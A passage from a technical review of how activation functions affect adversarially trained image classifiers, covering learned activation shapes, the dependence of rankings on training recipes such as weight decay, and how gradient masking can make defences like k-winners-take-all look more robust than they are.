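| PELU | 43.56% | 53.29% | 43.85% | 58.90% |
| Softplus | 44.64% | 49.41% | 44.41% | 49.14% |
| PSoftplus | 44.48% | 56.78% | 46.68% | 60.94% |
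| SiLU | 46.78% | 54.07% | 47.51% | 55.10% |
| PSiLU | 45.45% | 55.20% | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| PSSiLU | 44.70% | 58.21% | 48.26% | 61.96% |

With the generated images, PSSiLU beat ReLU by 4.5 points on ResNet-18 and 2.7 on WRN-28-10. The gain on ResNet-18 is large, given that switching to WRN-28-10, which has 25 million more parameters, raised ReLU's accuracy by only 5.6 points.

In 2021, the 61.96% was the best result in its category on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) later reported 61.66% for a standard WRN-28-10 trained with a million images from a better generator, and 65.11% after several changes to the architecture, including a fixed SiLU.

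Without the generated images, the learned shapes were often worse than the fixed ones. On ResNet-18, PELU scored 3.2 points below ELU and PSiLU scored 1.3 points below SiLU, even though training could have left α at its starting value. Dai and colleagues found that the learned functions reached higher robust accuracy on the training images but not on the test images. They concluded that learned shapes overfit easily and need more data or regularisation.

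The fixed smooth functions, by contrast, gained less than ReLU from the generated images. On WRN-28-10, the images added 13.3 points to ReLU's accuracy, 7.6 to SiLU's and only 4.7 to softplus's. This fits the evidence from Singla and colleagues that low curvature keeps a network from fitting its training images closely. Overfitting matters less with six million more images, so limiting how closely the network fits them helps little.

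Dai and colleagues also ran the comparison with VGG-16, TRADES, an attack limited by Euclidean distance, half a million additional real images, ImageNette and CIFAR-100. PSiLU beat ReLU in all 14 comparisons, including the four in the table. It beat the fixed SiLU in six of the seven comparisons with additional images but only three of the seven without. They trained each network only once, so the small differences mean little, but PSiLU's consistent advantage over ReLU is hard to attribute to chance.

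### What training did with the parameters

In the networks with learned PSiLU and PSoftplus, α rose until the functions looked much like ReLU. PReLU and PELU learned to give positive outputs for negative inputs. Dai and colleagues pointed out that both properties had also helped in the weak-attack tests.

But training adjusts α to reduce the loss on the training images, so the learned value helps the network fit those images and may not make it robust on new ones. The PReLU and PELU networks learned to give positive outputs for negative inputs, yet none of their eight results in the table is better than ReLU's. In the sweep by Singla and colleagues, LeakyReLU with a slope of −0.2 showed the same difference between fitting the training images and being robust on new ones.

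In the PSSiLU networks, β went to zero, which turned PSSiLU back into PSiLU. This is weak evidence about whether positive outputs are useful, because Dai and colleagues had added a penalty of 10|β| to the loss to stop PSSiLU from overfitting. A β of just 0.1 would have raised the loss by 1, while guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

PSSiLU still beat PSiLU by 3.0 points on ResNet-18 and 1.6 on WRN-28-10 with the generated images, which is puzzling because both ended up in the same family. Dai and colleagues took this as a sign that an extra parameter can help training reach a better minimum even if its final value is zero. The other experiments do not support this. Over all 14 comparisons, PSSiLU beat PSiLU four times, tied once and lost nine times. With the half-million real images, it lost by 2.3 points on WRN-28-10.

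### Expressivity or optimisation

Dai and colleagues proposed that learned parameters help in two ways, by letting the network represent more functions (expressivity) and by making good weights easier to find (optimisation). Their evidence for expressivity was higher accuracy on training images.

Greater expressivity cannot explain the gains of the most successful families. PSiLU is the Swish family, so a SiLU network can reproduce any PSiLU network by rescaling its weights and batch normalisation parameters. The same is true of softplus and PSoftplus. Learning α therefore does not let these networks compute anything new, yet it raised softplus from 49.14% to 60.94% on WRN-28-10. If β really reached zero, even the record PSSiLU network computed a function that the SiLU network, which scored 55.10%, could also compute.

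These improvements must come from optimisation, including the effect of any regularisation. Training can sharpen the activation in every layer at once by changing a single shared α, whereas in a SiLU network it would have to enlarge the batch normalisation gains in each layer separately. Weight decay would resist that if it applied to the gains. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that exempting the batch normalisation parameters from weight decay is crucial for smooth activations, which fits this explanation. Training SiLU and PSiLU networks with and without that exemption would test it directly.

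PReLU, PELU, and PSSiLU with a nonzero β do offer new shapes, but PReLU and PELU are the ones that never beat ReLU in the table.

### Whether the weak-attack results carry over

The preference for higher curvature carried over to adversarial training, at least when there was plenty of data. Yu and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in their sweep of adversarially trained networks.

The preference for positive outputs did not carry over reliably. The fairest test in the study fixed β at 0.3, so that a ResNet-18 had to use positive outputs and could learn only α. With the generated images, it reached 56.8%, 1.6 points above PSiLU. Without them, it reached 42.7%, 2.8 points below PSiLU and 1.9 below ReLU. Any benefit of positive outputs therefore depends on the amount of data.

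Other comparisons also suggest that the sign of the output matters little. PSoftplus, which is positive for every negative input, did worse than PSiLU, which is negative for those inputs, in nine of the 14 comparisons. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the two forms did about equally well at equal curvature. SmoothReLU, which does not respond to negative inputs, beat ReLU on ImageNet. However, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) had reported that CIFAR-10 models seemed to do better with activations that never go negative.

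In another version of this view, GELU succeeds because it keeps some information about negative inputs, whatever the sign of the output. Yu and colleagues argued this when they proposed RCR-AF in 2025, but their own best setting counts against it. At α = 36, RCR-AF turns an input of −0.1 into 0.0007, so it discards negative inputs almost as thoroughly as ReLU.

A more general reason for caution about weak attacks is that they can hide large differences in robustness. In *KAN-Robust-Bench*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) adversarially trained two networks that scored 63% and 64% under a one-step attack at a budget of 0.03, but 39% and 55% under PGD-10 at nearly the same budget.

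### Later work on adjustable and learned shapes

Peng and colleagues tested learned activations on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 and a fast form of adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-10 at 4/255.

| Activation | Learned? | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReLU | yes | 55.81% | 30.38% |
| ReLU | no | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| PSSiLU | yes | 57.43% | 32.22% |
| GELU | no | 57.48% | 33.12% |
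| PSiLU | yes | 56.38% | 33.76% |
| SiLU | no | 58.19% | 34.07% |

Peng and colleagues recommended smooth functions without learned parameters. The difference between PSiLU and SiLU is small, but PSSiLU's deficit of almost two points is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.15 across repeated runs of the ReLU network. These results cast some doubt on the idea that learned shapes only need more data, because ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, 26 times as many as CIFAR-10. But it also has a hundred times as many classes, so the comparison is only a rough one.

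*Curvature Tuning* (2025) uses normally trained networks and changes the activation only after training. It replaces ReLU with the average of a Swish and a softplus function. Swish alone would lower a unit's average output and softplus alone would raise it, and in a deep network such shifts add up and spoil the predictions. Averaging the two functions roughly cancels the shift. The response to negative inputs clearly matters here, because the weights cannot adapt to it. The reported gains in robust accuracy, 12% for ResNet-18 and 348% for ResNet-50, are relative, and the second is possible only from a low starting point. The paper also chooses the method's parameter by trying values on the test set, which favours the method further.

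Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) take learned shapes much further by learning a separate curve for each connection instead of sharing one function among all units. Each curve is usually a spline (polynomial pieces joined end to end), and each unit adds up the results. Earlier comparisons reviewed by Meymani and Razavi-Far give conflicting results on whether KANs are more robust than ordinary networks. Their own study compares three image classifiers built partly from KAN layers and trained on a mixture of clean images and PGD-10 examples at 8/255. Under PGD-50, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.4% for KAN-Mixers, 38.0% for KANICE and 54.6% for PoolKANNeXt.

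These numbers don't establish whether learning the curves helped. The study has no matching ReLU networks and does not use AutoAttack, and PoolKANNeXt, the most robust of the three on CIFAR-10, also contains GELU and Swish. The C&W attack may also not have worked properly. It searches for the smallest change that fools the network and has no fixed budget, so it should defeat an undefended network almost every time. Yet the undefended KANs still classified 25% to 28% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly under C&W, compared with only 2% to 8% under PGD, which was limited to changes within 8/255.

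## The view that the training recipe decides whether the activation matters

With extra training images, Dai and colleagues found SiLU 4.2 points less robust than ReLU on WRN-28-10. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, had also trained this architecture with extra images, using a ten-step attack, and found SiLU 1.1 points more robust. Both papers compared the same activation functions, so the reversal must come from another difference, such as the choice of extra images, learning-rate schedule, weight decay or stopping point.

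Some researchers have concluded from results like these that activation rankings mostly reflect the training recipe. Each function may have its own best settings, so an experiment that trains every function with one recipe, often one developed for ReLU, may partly measure how well each function suits that recipe. This matters because ordinary settings can change robust accuracy by several times as much as most reported gains from activation functions.

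### Weight decay and other neglected settings

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues compared the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. The methods used three values of weight decay, trained for 30 to 300 epochs, and had batch sizes from 32 to 256 images. Benchmarks that rank the published networks don't account for these differences.

Pang and colleagues then varied the settings themselves. They trained for 110 epochs with PGD-10 at a budget of 8/255 and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. For WRN-34-10, the results were:

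| Weight decay | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | ReLU | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | ReLU | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.0005 | Softplus | 86.60% | 56.44% | 52.70% |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with softplus increased accuracy by half a point under AutoAttack and slightly reduced it under PGD-10. The change in weight decay barely affected clean accuracy, so tuning on clean images would not have revealed the gain in robustness.

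This could produce a false result. Suppose one team trains ReLU with a weight decay of 0.0002, as nine of the 21 methods did, and another trains softplus with 0.0005. Softplus would appear to be 4.0 points more robust under AutoAttack, but 3.5 of those points would come from the difference in weight decay.

The effect of these small weight decay values accumulates over training. With the learning rate and batch size that Pang and colleagues used, and the usual momentum of 0.9, a weight that received no other updates would halve every 3.5 epochs at 0.0005 and every 18 epochs at 0.0001. The networks with lower weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier. Overfitting does not fully explain their lower robustness. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 40, before these networks had started to overfit, the networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one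 with a weight decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust.

Other settings had similarly large effects. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD-10 by 6.4 points, or by only 1.1 points if the learning rate increased in proportion. Switching ResNet-18 from gradient descent with momentum to the Adam optimiser lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points.

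The same problem affects comparisons of training methods. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased the AutoAttack accuracy of a WRN-34-20 trained with TRADES from 50.6% to 54.4%. This put TRADES, a 2019 method, ahead of every newer method in a 2020 ranking of networks trained without extra data.

### Smaller gains on larger networks

Network size also affected the gain from smoothness. Pang and colleagues used the shape parameters that Xie and colleagues had recommended for ImageNet, which for softplus means α = 10. With weight decay fixed at 0.0005, the AutoAttack results were:

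| Training method | Network | ReLU | Softplus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 49.06% | 50.51% | 1.45 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 53.80% | 53.88% | 0.08 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-20 | 54.39% | 54.21% | −0.18 |
| PGD | WRN-34-10 | 52.19% | 52.70% | 0.51 |
| PGD | WRN-34-20 | 53.26% | 53.64% | 0.38 |

Pang and colleagues concluded that smoothness helps most when a network has too little capacity for adversarial training. Five runs of the TRADES network on WRN-34-10 had a standard deviation of 0.10 points, so the two differences in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance. The gain on ResNet-18 is much too large to be due to chance, unless small networks vary far more between runs.

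Singla and colleagues also found that SiLU's advantage over ReLU disappeared in their widest networks. Most of the CIFAR-10 evidence on activation functions comes from ResNet-18, and the two studies suggest that it is risky to extrapolate from it to the much larger networks that hold robustness records.

### Whether non-negative outputs help on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues also compared eight activation functions on ResNet-18:

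| Activation | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.0005 | 82.80% | 54.30% |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | 82.52% | 53.58% |
| LeakyReLU | 0.0005 | 82.11% | 53.25% |
| GELU | 0.0005 | 80.42% | 52.21% |
| ELU | 0.00005 | 82.17% | 52.08% |
| CELU | 0.00005 | 81.37% | 51.37% |
| SELU | 0.00005 | 78.88% | 49.53% |
| Tanh | 0.00005 | 80.13% | 49.12% |

Softplus and ReLU, the only two functions tested that never give negative outputs, came first and second. Pang and colleagues inferred that CIFAR-10 models seem to do better with such functions.

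Their own results on weight decay undermine this inference. They trained the bottom four functions with a tenth of the usual weight decay because these functions did much worse with the usual value. But on the larger WRN-34-10, lowering ReLU's weight decay to a fifth of the usual value had lowered its score by seven points. An intermediate value might have suited ELU and its relatives better than the usual value or a tenth of it, but the table has no results for one.

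That leaves LeakyReLU and GELU as the only functions with negative outputs that received the same treatment as ReLU. LeakyReLU was 0.3 points behind, which is too little to mean much. GELU was 1.4 points behind, but it also differs from ReLU in smoothness and curvature.

### The gain from SiLU next to other gains

Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 150 networks to find out how much robustness adversarial training could achieve. Most experiments changed one part of a standard recipe, so the effect of the activation function can be compared directly with those of other choices. The baseline was a ReLU WRN-28-10, trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and stopped early using separate validation images. They ran each experiment with and without 500,000 extra images, taken from a large web collection and labelled by a separate classifier. For testing, they combined parts of AutoAttack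 with another strong attack.

| Activation | Without extra images | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| LeakyReLU | 51.00% | 58.55% |
| ReLU | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| GELU | 50.66% | 59.37% |
| Softplus | 50.61% | 57.83% |
| ELU | 49.20% | 56.48% |

SiLU came first in both columns. (Its gain without extra images is 0.6 points in the table but 0.8 in the paper's text.) The ReLU figures come from ten runs, which varied by about a quarter of a point. For each of the other functions, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on the validation images, which gives those functions a slight advantage. SiLU's lead with extra images is too large for this to explain, but its lead without them is less certain.

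When Gowal and colleagues added data, GELU rose from fourth to second, and the other five functions stayed in the same order relative to one another. They reported that, apart from SiLU, the ranking changed, but a single function's move gives only limited support to the idea that rankings depend on the amount of data. Stronger evidence comes from the conflict with Dai and colleagues, who found that six million generated images helped ReLU much more than SiLU.

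SiLU's gain was modest compared with the effects of other changes to the recipe:

| Change | Gain without extra images | Gain with extra images |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU to SiLU | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| PGD training to TRADES | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Adding weight averaging | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| No weight decay to 0.0005 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

Weight averaging means testing the network with a running average of its recent weights instead of the latest ones. The extra images themselves added 7.6 points to the ReLU network's score. However, switching to SiLU takes far fewer resources than most of these changes and adds no weights. WRN-46-20 has more than five times as many weights as WRN-28-10.

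Robust accuracy also depended on training length. Without extra images, it rose from 47.3% after 50 epochs to 50.8% after 200, then fell to 50.2% after 400. A cosine learning rate schedule gave 47.5%, 3.3 points below the baseline's stepwise schedule.

Lowering the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduced accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points for Pang and colleagues, but Gowal and colleagues lost less than 0.1 points when they trained without extra images. Both teams used wide residual networks and first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, so neither the general design nor the timing of that cut explains the difference. Evidently the effect of weight decay depends on the rest of the recipe, which makes it hard to correct for after an experiment is over.

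### Tuning weight decay for each activation

If each function has its own best settings, a fair comparison should tune them for each function first. Huang, Lu and colleagues did this for weight decay in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022). They suspected that earlier claims for smooth functions relied too heavily on small networks, CIFAR-10 and a single set of hyperparameters. The study covers more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks, although 855 of these tested depth and width.

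They compared ReLU with softplus, SiLU and GELU, training each with weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. They also tested whether weight decay should apply to the gain and bias of batch normalisation. Exempting these two parameters was crucial for the smooth functions, because their effective shape, unlike ReLU's, depends on the gain. The best weight decay differed between functions and was generally towards the high end of the range. Since 0.0005 was the highest value they tried, some functions might have done better with stronger weight decay.

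Huang and colleagues then compared the functions at their best settings under two recipes. Both recipes used the TRADES loss and a ten-step attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| | Baseline recipe | Advanced recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 400 |
| Batch size | 128 | 512 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Weight averaging | no | yes |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
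| Result | ReLU ahead in most cases | SiLU ahead |

Under the baseline recipe, the smooth functions failed to beat ReLU in most combinations of dataset and network size, even after tuning. Under the advanced recipe, the smooth functions, particularly SiLU, gave what Huang and colleagues call "meaningful improvements". This is the best evidence for the recipe view, because the same team got opposite rankings from two reasonable recipes while using the same code and tuning weight decay separately for each function.

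The advanced recipe also changed the attack's step size, so at least five things differed at once, and it is unclear which part of the recipe caused the reversal. Longer training may be the cause, because SiLU networks fitted their training images less closely in the experiments by Singla and colleagues and might need more time to catch up. But Yu, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 400 epochs with weight averaging in their 2025 experiments, and neither SiLU nor GELU beat ReLU. Longer training and weight averaging are therefore not enough on their own to cause the reversal. The 2025 experiments also used a smaller network and trained with PGD instead of TRADES, and either difference could matter.

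Huang and colleagues chose ReLU for their residual block, a choice that fits their results with the baseline recipe better than those with advanced recipes. Advanced recipes generally produce more robust networks. For example, RobustResNet-A1, the smallest network in their new family, reached 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with the baseline recipe and 59.4% with an advanced recipe that also mixed patches from different images. Someone who wants the highest robustness would therefore use an advanced recipe, and the evidence from those recipes favours SiLU. If the recipe decides whether the activation function matters, that is a reason to test functions under the recipe one plans to use rather than ignore the choice.

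The position of the activation function in the network also mattered. Placing the activation before each convolution instead of after it made networks substantially more robust when they used the basic residual block, as most wide residual networks do. The position made little difference in the bottleneck block, which narrows the representation before the main convolution. Experiments that compare activation functions in different blocks may therefore disagree even when their training settings match.

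The benefit of other architectural changes also depends on the training recipe. Under PGD-20, RobustResNet-A1 beat WRN-28-10 by 5.2 points after ordinary PGD training, by 2.8 after TRADES, and by 1.7 after MART, a method that puts more weight on misclassified images.

### Eleven functions and two learning-rate schedules

Dang and colleagues tested 66 combinations of activation function, training attack and learning-rate schedule, and concluded more broadly in December 2025 that ReLU usually performs best. They wrote that most of the alternatives could beat ReLU on clean accuracy or robust accuracy, but not on both.

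Their detailed findings are less favourable to ReLU. They recommend ReLU when the learning rate is fixed, but when it changes they suggest TELU, x·tanh(eˣ), which gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. For training attacks with many steps, they recommend CELU. It did better on both measures, which contradicts their general claim.

Dang and colleagues expected functions with corners to give poor gradients and varied the learning-rate schedule to compensate, but ReLU did worse with the declining rate. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally lowers the learning rate, as all the recipes above do, so ReLU's advantage at a fixed rate has limited practical relevance.

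The ranking relies on a single-step attack, so the study is more useful as an example of a ranking that changed with the training recipe than as evidence for any one activation function.

### Controlled comparisons on ImageNet

The recipe view has most trouble with ImageNet, where smooth functions have done better more consistently. Three of the experiments described earlier compared ReLU with GELU in a standard ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255:

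| Experiment | Training | Test | ReLU | GELU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (2021) | one-step attack | AutoAttack | 26.4% | 35.5% | 9.1 |
| Peng and colleagues (2023) | fast adversarial training | PGD-10 | 30.6% | 33.1% | 2.5 |
| Croce and Hein (2022) | ordinary training, then 16 epochs with a one-step attack | two PGD variants from AutoAttack | 28.1% | 29.6% | 1.5 |

The network, dataset, budget and pair of functions are the same in each row, but the gain varies sixfold. The tests differ, but not by enough to explain this. Based on Bai and colleagues' results under PGD-5 and PGD-100, the gap between their networks under PGD-10 was probably at least twice the 2.5 points that Peng and colleagues measured. The training clearly differed a great deal, since Peng and colleagues' networks had clean accuracies about ten points lower.

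On ImageNet, the training recipe seems to affect how much GELU helps more than whether it helps. GELU beat ReLU in each comparison, although its smallest lead is within the margin of error. SiLU also beat ReLU, by 3.5 points in Peng and colleagues' experiments and by 9.3 points in Xie and colleagues'. Results on CIFAR-10 are less consistent.

The contrast may come from the strength of the attack used in training. Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so these experiments used one-step attacks or others that need similarly little compute, while most of the CIFAR-10 experiments used seven to ten steps. Gowal and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that Xie and colleagues had found their gains with weak training attacks. If smooth functions mainly make a weak attack more effective, their advantage should shrink as the attack takes more steps. But when Xie and colleagues trained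 their ReLU network with a second attack step, it gained only 0.6 points, so at least the first extra step did little to close the gap.

Another possible explanation is capacity. ResNet-50 is a small network for ImageNet. It has about 25 million weights, fewer than the 36 million of WRN-28-10, and must separate a thousand classes instead of ten. If Pang and colleagues are right that smoothness helps most when capacity is limited, capacity would explain why the gain is large on ResNet-50 and almost zero on WRN-34-20 with CIFAR-10. Training much larger ImageNet networks, once with ReLU and once with GELU, would test this. If capacity is the explanation, GELU's advantage should shrink as the networks grow.

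### Why common use is weaker evidence

Smooth functions are common in networks that have set robustness records, but this does not show that they caused the records. Gowal and colleagues' largest network, WRN-70-16, reached 65.88% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with extra images, compared with a previous best of 59.53%. It combined SiLU with TRADES, weight averaging, a larger share of extra images in each batch and seven times as many weights as WRN-28-10. They reported no ReLU version of it. In their controlled comparison on the smaller network, SiLU contributed about one point.

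Later teams often adopted a successful recipe in full. The advanced recipe of Huang and colleagues follows the one from Gowal's group, and they cite two 2021 papers from that group among those that use SiLU. Peng and colleagues also used SiLU in their 2023 record attempt, but they compared it with other functions first. A function can therefore appear in many leading networks even though very few independent tests support it.

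The same caution applies to transformers. The designers of DeiT-S chose GELU for ordinary training. Bai and colleagues matched its robustness by changing the activation function in a ResNet-50, but this does not show how much DeiT-S itself depends on GELU. Croce and Hein's experiments hint that it could depend on GELU substantially, because GELU helped their ResNet-50 much more when a patchified first layer made it read the image as separate squares, as DeiT-S does.

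## Whether a measured gain is robustness or gradient masking

A new activation function can raise measured robust accuracy by reducing the number of images that have a harmful perturbation within the budget. It can also raise it through gradient masking, which makes the attack worse at finding the harmful perturbations that exist. Activation functions can cause gradient masking because their slopes multiply every gradient that the attack uses.

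### How an activation function can mislead an attack

A function saturates where its graph levels off. For example, a classifier with one input pixel x and one unit might output tanh(1000(x − 0.48)), where a positive output means class A and a negative output means class B. The clean pixel is 0.50, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.03.

| Pixel | Activation input | Output | Exact gradient |
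|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (clean) | 20 | 1.0000 | 0.000000000000017 |
| 0.485 | 5 | 0.9999 | 0.18 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.47 | −10 | −1.0000 | 0.000008 |

Lowering the pixel to 0.47 changes the class, but the gradient at the clean pixel is almost zero. An l-infinity step uses only the gradient's sign, so the attack should still work in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(20) rounds to exactly 1. Software usually computes the slope as 1 − tanh², which is then exactly 0, so the pixel never moves, however many steps the attack takes. Even without rounding, a second unit that contributed a gradient of 0.001 in the other direction would determine the sign.

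In this example, a random starting point would let the attack succeed nearly a third of the time. It helps less on a real image, where random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel out. A gradient-free attack that tried both ends of the permitted range would succeed at once.

Discontinuities cause a different failure. If a unit rounds its output to the nearest tenth, its graph is a staircase whose slope is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. The output still rises with the input overall, but the gradient doesn't reflect this.

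Near a sharp bend, the gradient is correct only for a very short distance. The earlier example with two ReLU units was a mild case: the attack moved the wrong way because one unit was just below its corner. Smooth activations can have the same problem. The slope of a softplus with α = 1,000 rises from 0.007 to 0.993 as its input goes from −0.005 to 0.005, so a step of ordinary size can jump over the bend.

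### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, many researchers had mistaken gradient masking for robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random, or too small or large to use. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the other two defences was adversarial training as proposed by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

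One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, when combined with adversarial training, was 80%. In the original results, perturbations computed on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than the attack aimed at the network itself did, which was a warning sign of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

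Their attack left the forward pass unchanged but, in the backward pass, replaced the part of the network that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. Xie and colleagues later used the same technique for training, with ReLU in the forward pass and the slope of a softplus in the backward pass.

### Activation functions as defences

Some researchers proposed activation functions specifically as defences. Dai and colleagues mention two early examples, neither of which was evaluated with adversarial training. Zantedeschi and colleagues used bounded activations in 2017, and Rakin and colleagues used quantised activations in 2018. A bounded function has a maximum output, and its slope is zero once it reaches that maximum. A quantised function allows only a few output levels, like the staircase above. Both can therefore deprive an attack of gradients whether or not they make the network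 more robust. Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that Zantedeschi and colleagues' defence was not robust.

RCR-AF is also bounded, and its gradient is zero for activation inputs outside its limits. Gradient masking probably does not explain its gain, though, because softplus without limits later did about as well.

The best-documented case is k-winners-take-all, or k-WTA. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, designed it to destroy the gradients that attackers rely on. It keeps the k largest values in a whole layer and sets the others to zero, rather than treating each unit separately.

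Suppose a layer has the values 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and −0.20, and the next unit multiplies them by 1, 2, −3 and 1 and adds the results. With k = 2, the layer keeps only its two largest values, 0.90 and 0.50, so the next unit receives 1.90. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value from 0.49 to 0.51, that value replaces the second, and the next unit receives −0.63. With ReLU, the same change would only lower the sum from 0.43 to 0.37. The gradient before the change does not reflect the jump, because the third value was not being passed on.

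Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a single layer with random weights, such changes of winners become more closely packed as the layer gets wider, so an attacker altering an image would meet jumps almost everywhere. They argued that training still works because, in a wide layer, different training images activate almost separate sets of units. Each weight update therefore changes the winners for only a few images, and the average loss stays nearly smooth. They knew of no smooth approximation that an attacker could substitute, and expected any approximation's errors to build up from layer to layer.

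### What remained of the k-WTA result

The original tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031, and each model's score was its lowest accuracy across several attacks. k-WTA did better than ReLU with all four training methods, and the version that kept a tenth of each layer's values did best.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested that version at 8/255 in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Running ordinary PGD for longer did not help much. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then averaged the gradient over many randomly shifted copies of the image, so it reflected the general slope of the loss instead of the tiny flat region around one point.

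| Training | ReLU, original tests | k-WTA, original tests | k-WTA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The adversarially trained k-WTA network was therefore far less robust than an ordinary adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that k-WTA makes adversarial training worse. Adversarial training also relies on an attack, and if that attack follows useless gradients, the network trains on perturbations that are barely harmful.

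Xiao and colleagues had looked for masking using perturbations transferred from another network, which often damage a masked network more than a direct attack does. Their adversarially trained network showed the opposite pattern, keeping 73.4% accuracy under perturbations from a VGG-19 network and 51.4% under direct PGD. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes this transfer test as weak, since the attacker could neither query the network nor use its training data. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of 50% robustness.

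### Checks for masking

Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of masking, and later work added others. They suggest five checks:

- Give the attack more steps and more random starts. Accuracy should fall and then level off. If a one-step attack does better than one with many steps, the longer attack is getting stuck.
- Increase the budget. Accuracy should fall to zero eventually, because an attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the whole picture.
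- Run an attack that uses no gradients. It has less information than a gradient-based attack, so if it succeeds on more images, the gradients are misleading.
- Transfer perturbations from another network. If they do more damage than a direct attack, something is wrong with the direct attack. If they do less, this proves little, as k-WTA showed.
- Design an attack for the particular defence, knowing exactly how it works. This adaptive attack is the most demanding check.

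Failing one of the first four checks is good evidence of masking, but passing them all does not rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticised treating five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test. They worked on defences that add random noise, but the logic applies generally, because however many attacks fail, a single better one could still refute a claim of robustness.

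Poorly designed adaptive attacks have the same limitation. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they studied, even though nearly all had already undergone some form of adaptive testing. Often the earlier evaluation had reused an attack built for a different defence.

### Which checks the activation studies ran

The table covers the tests behind the activation comparisons described in earlier sections, not every experiment in each paper.

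| Study | More steps | Larger budget | Gradient-free attack | Transferred attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, ImageNet | 5 to 200 | 8/255 and 16/255 | no | no | one-step, on ReLU |
| Xie and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | no | no | in AutoAttack | no | no |
| Bai and colleagues | 5 and 100 | no | in AutoAttack | no | no |
| Singla and colleagues | no | no | no | no | no |
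| Dai and colleagues | no | no | Square Attack and AutoAttack | no | no |
| Pang and colleagues | no | no | in AutoAttack, for ReLU and softplus | no | no |
| Gowal and colleagues | no | no | in AutoAttack, for the record network | no | no |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | no | no | in AutoAttack | no | no |
| Dang and colleagues | no | no | no | no | no |

On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues checked their SiLU network most thoroughly, and none of the results suggest gradient masking. Its robust accuracy was 48.7% under PGD-5, 43.7% under PGD-10, 42.7% under PGD-50 and 42.3% under PGD-200, so the attack had nearly stopped improving. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and at 16/255 the attack succeeded on every image.

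But an attack that has stopped improving may not have found the worst perturbation. In the later ImageNet experiment by Bai and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered accuracy below the PGD-100 result by 4.8 points for GELU and 5.9 for ReLU. PGD-100 had therefore overstated robustness for both, by similar amounts. GELU's lead grew under the stronger attack, so of all the gains attributed to activation functions, this one has the strongest evidence against gradient masking.

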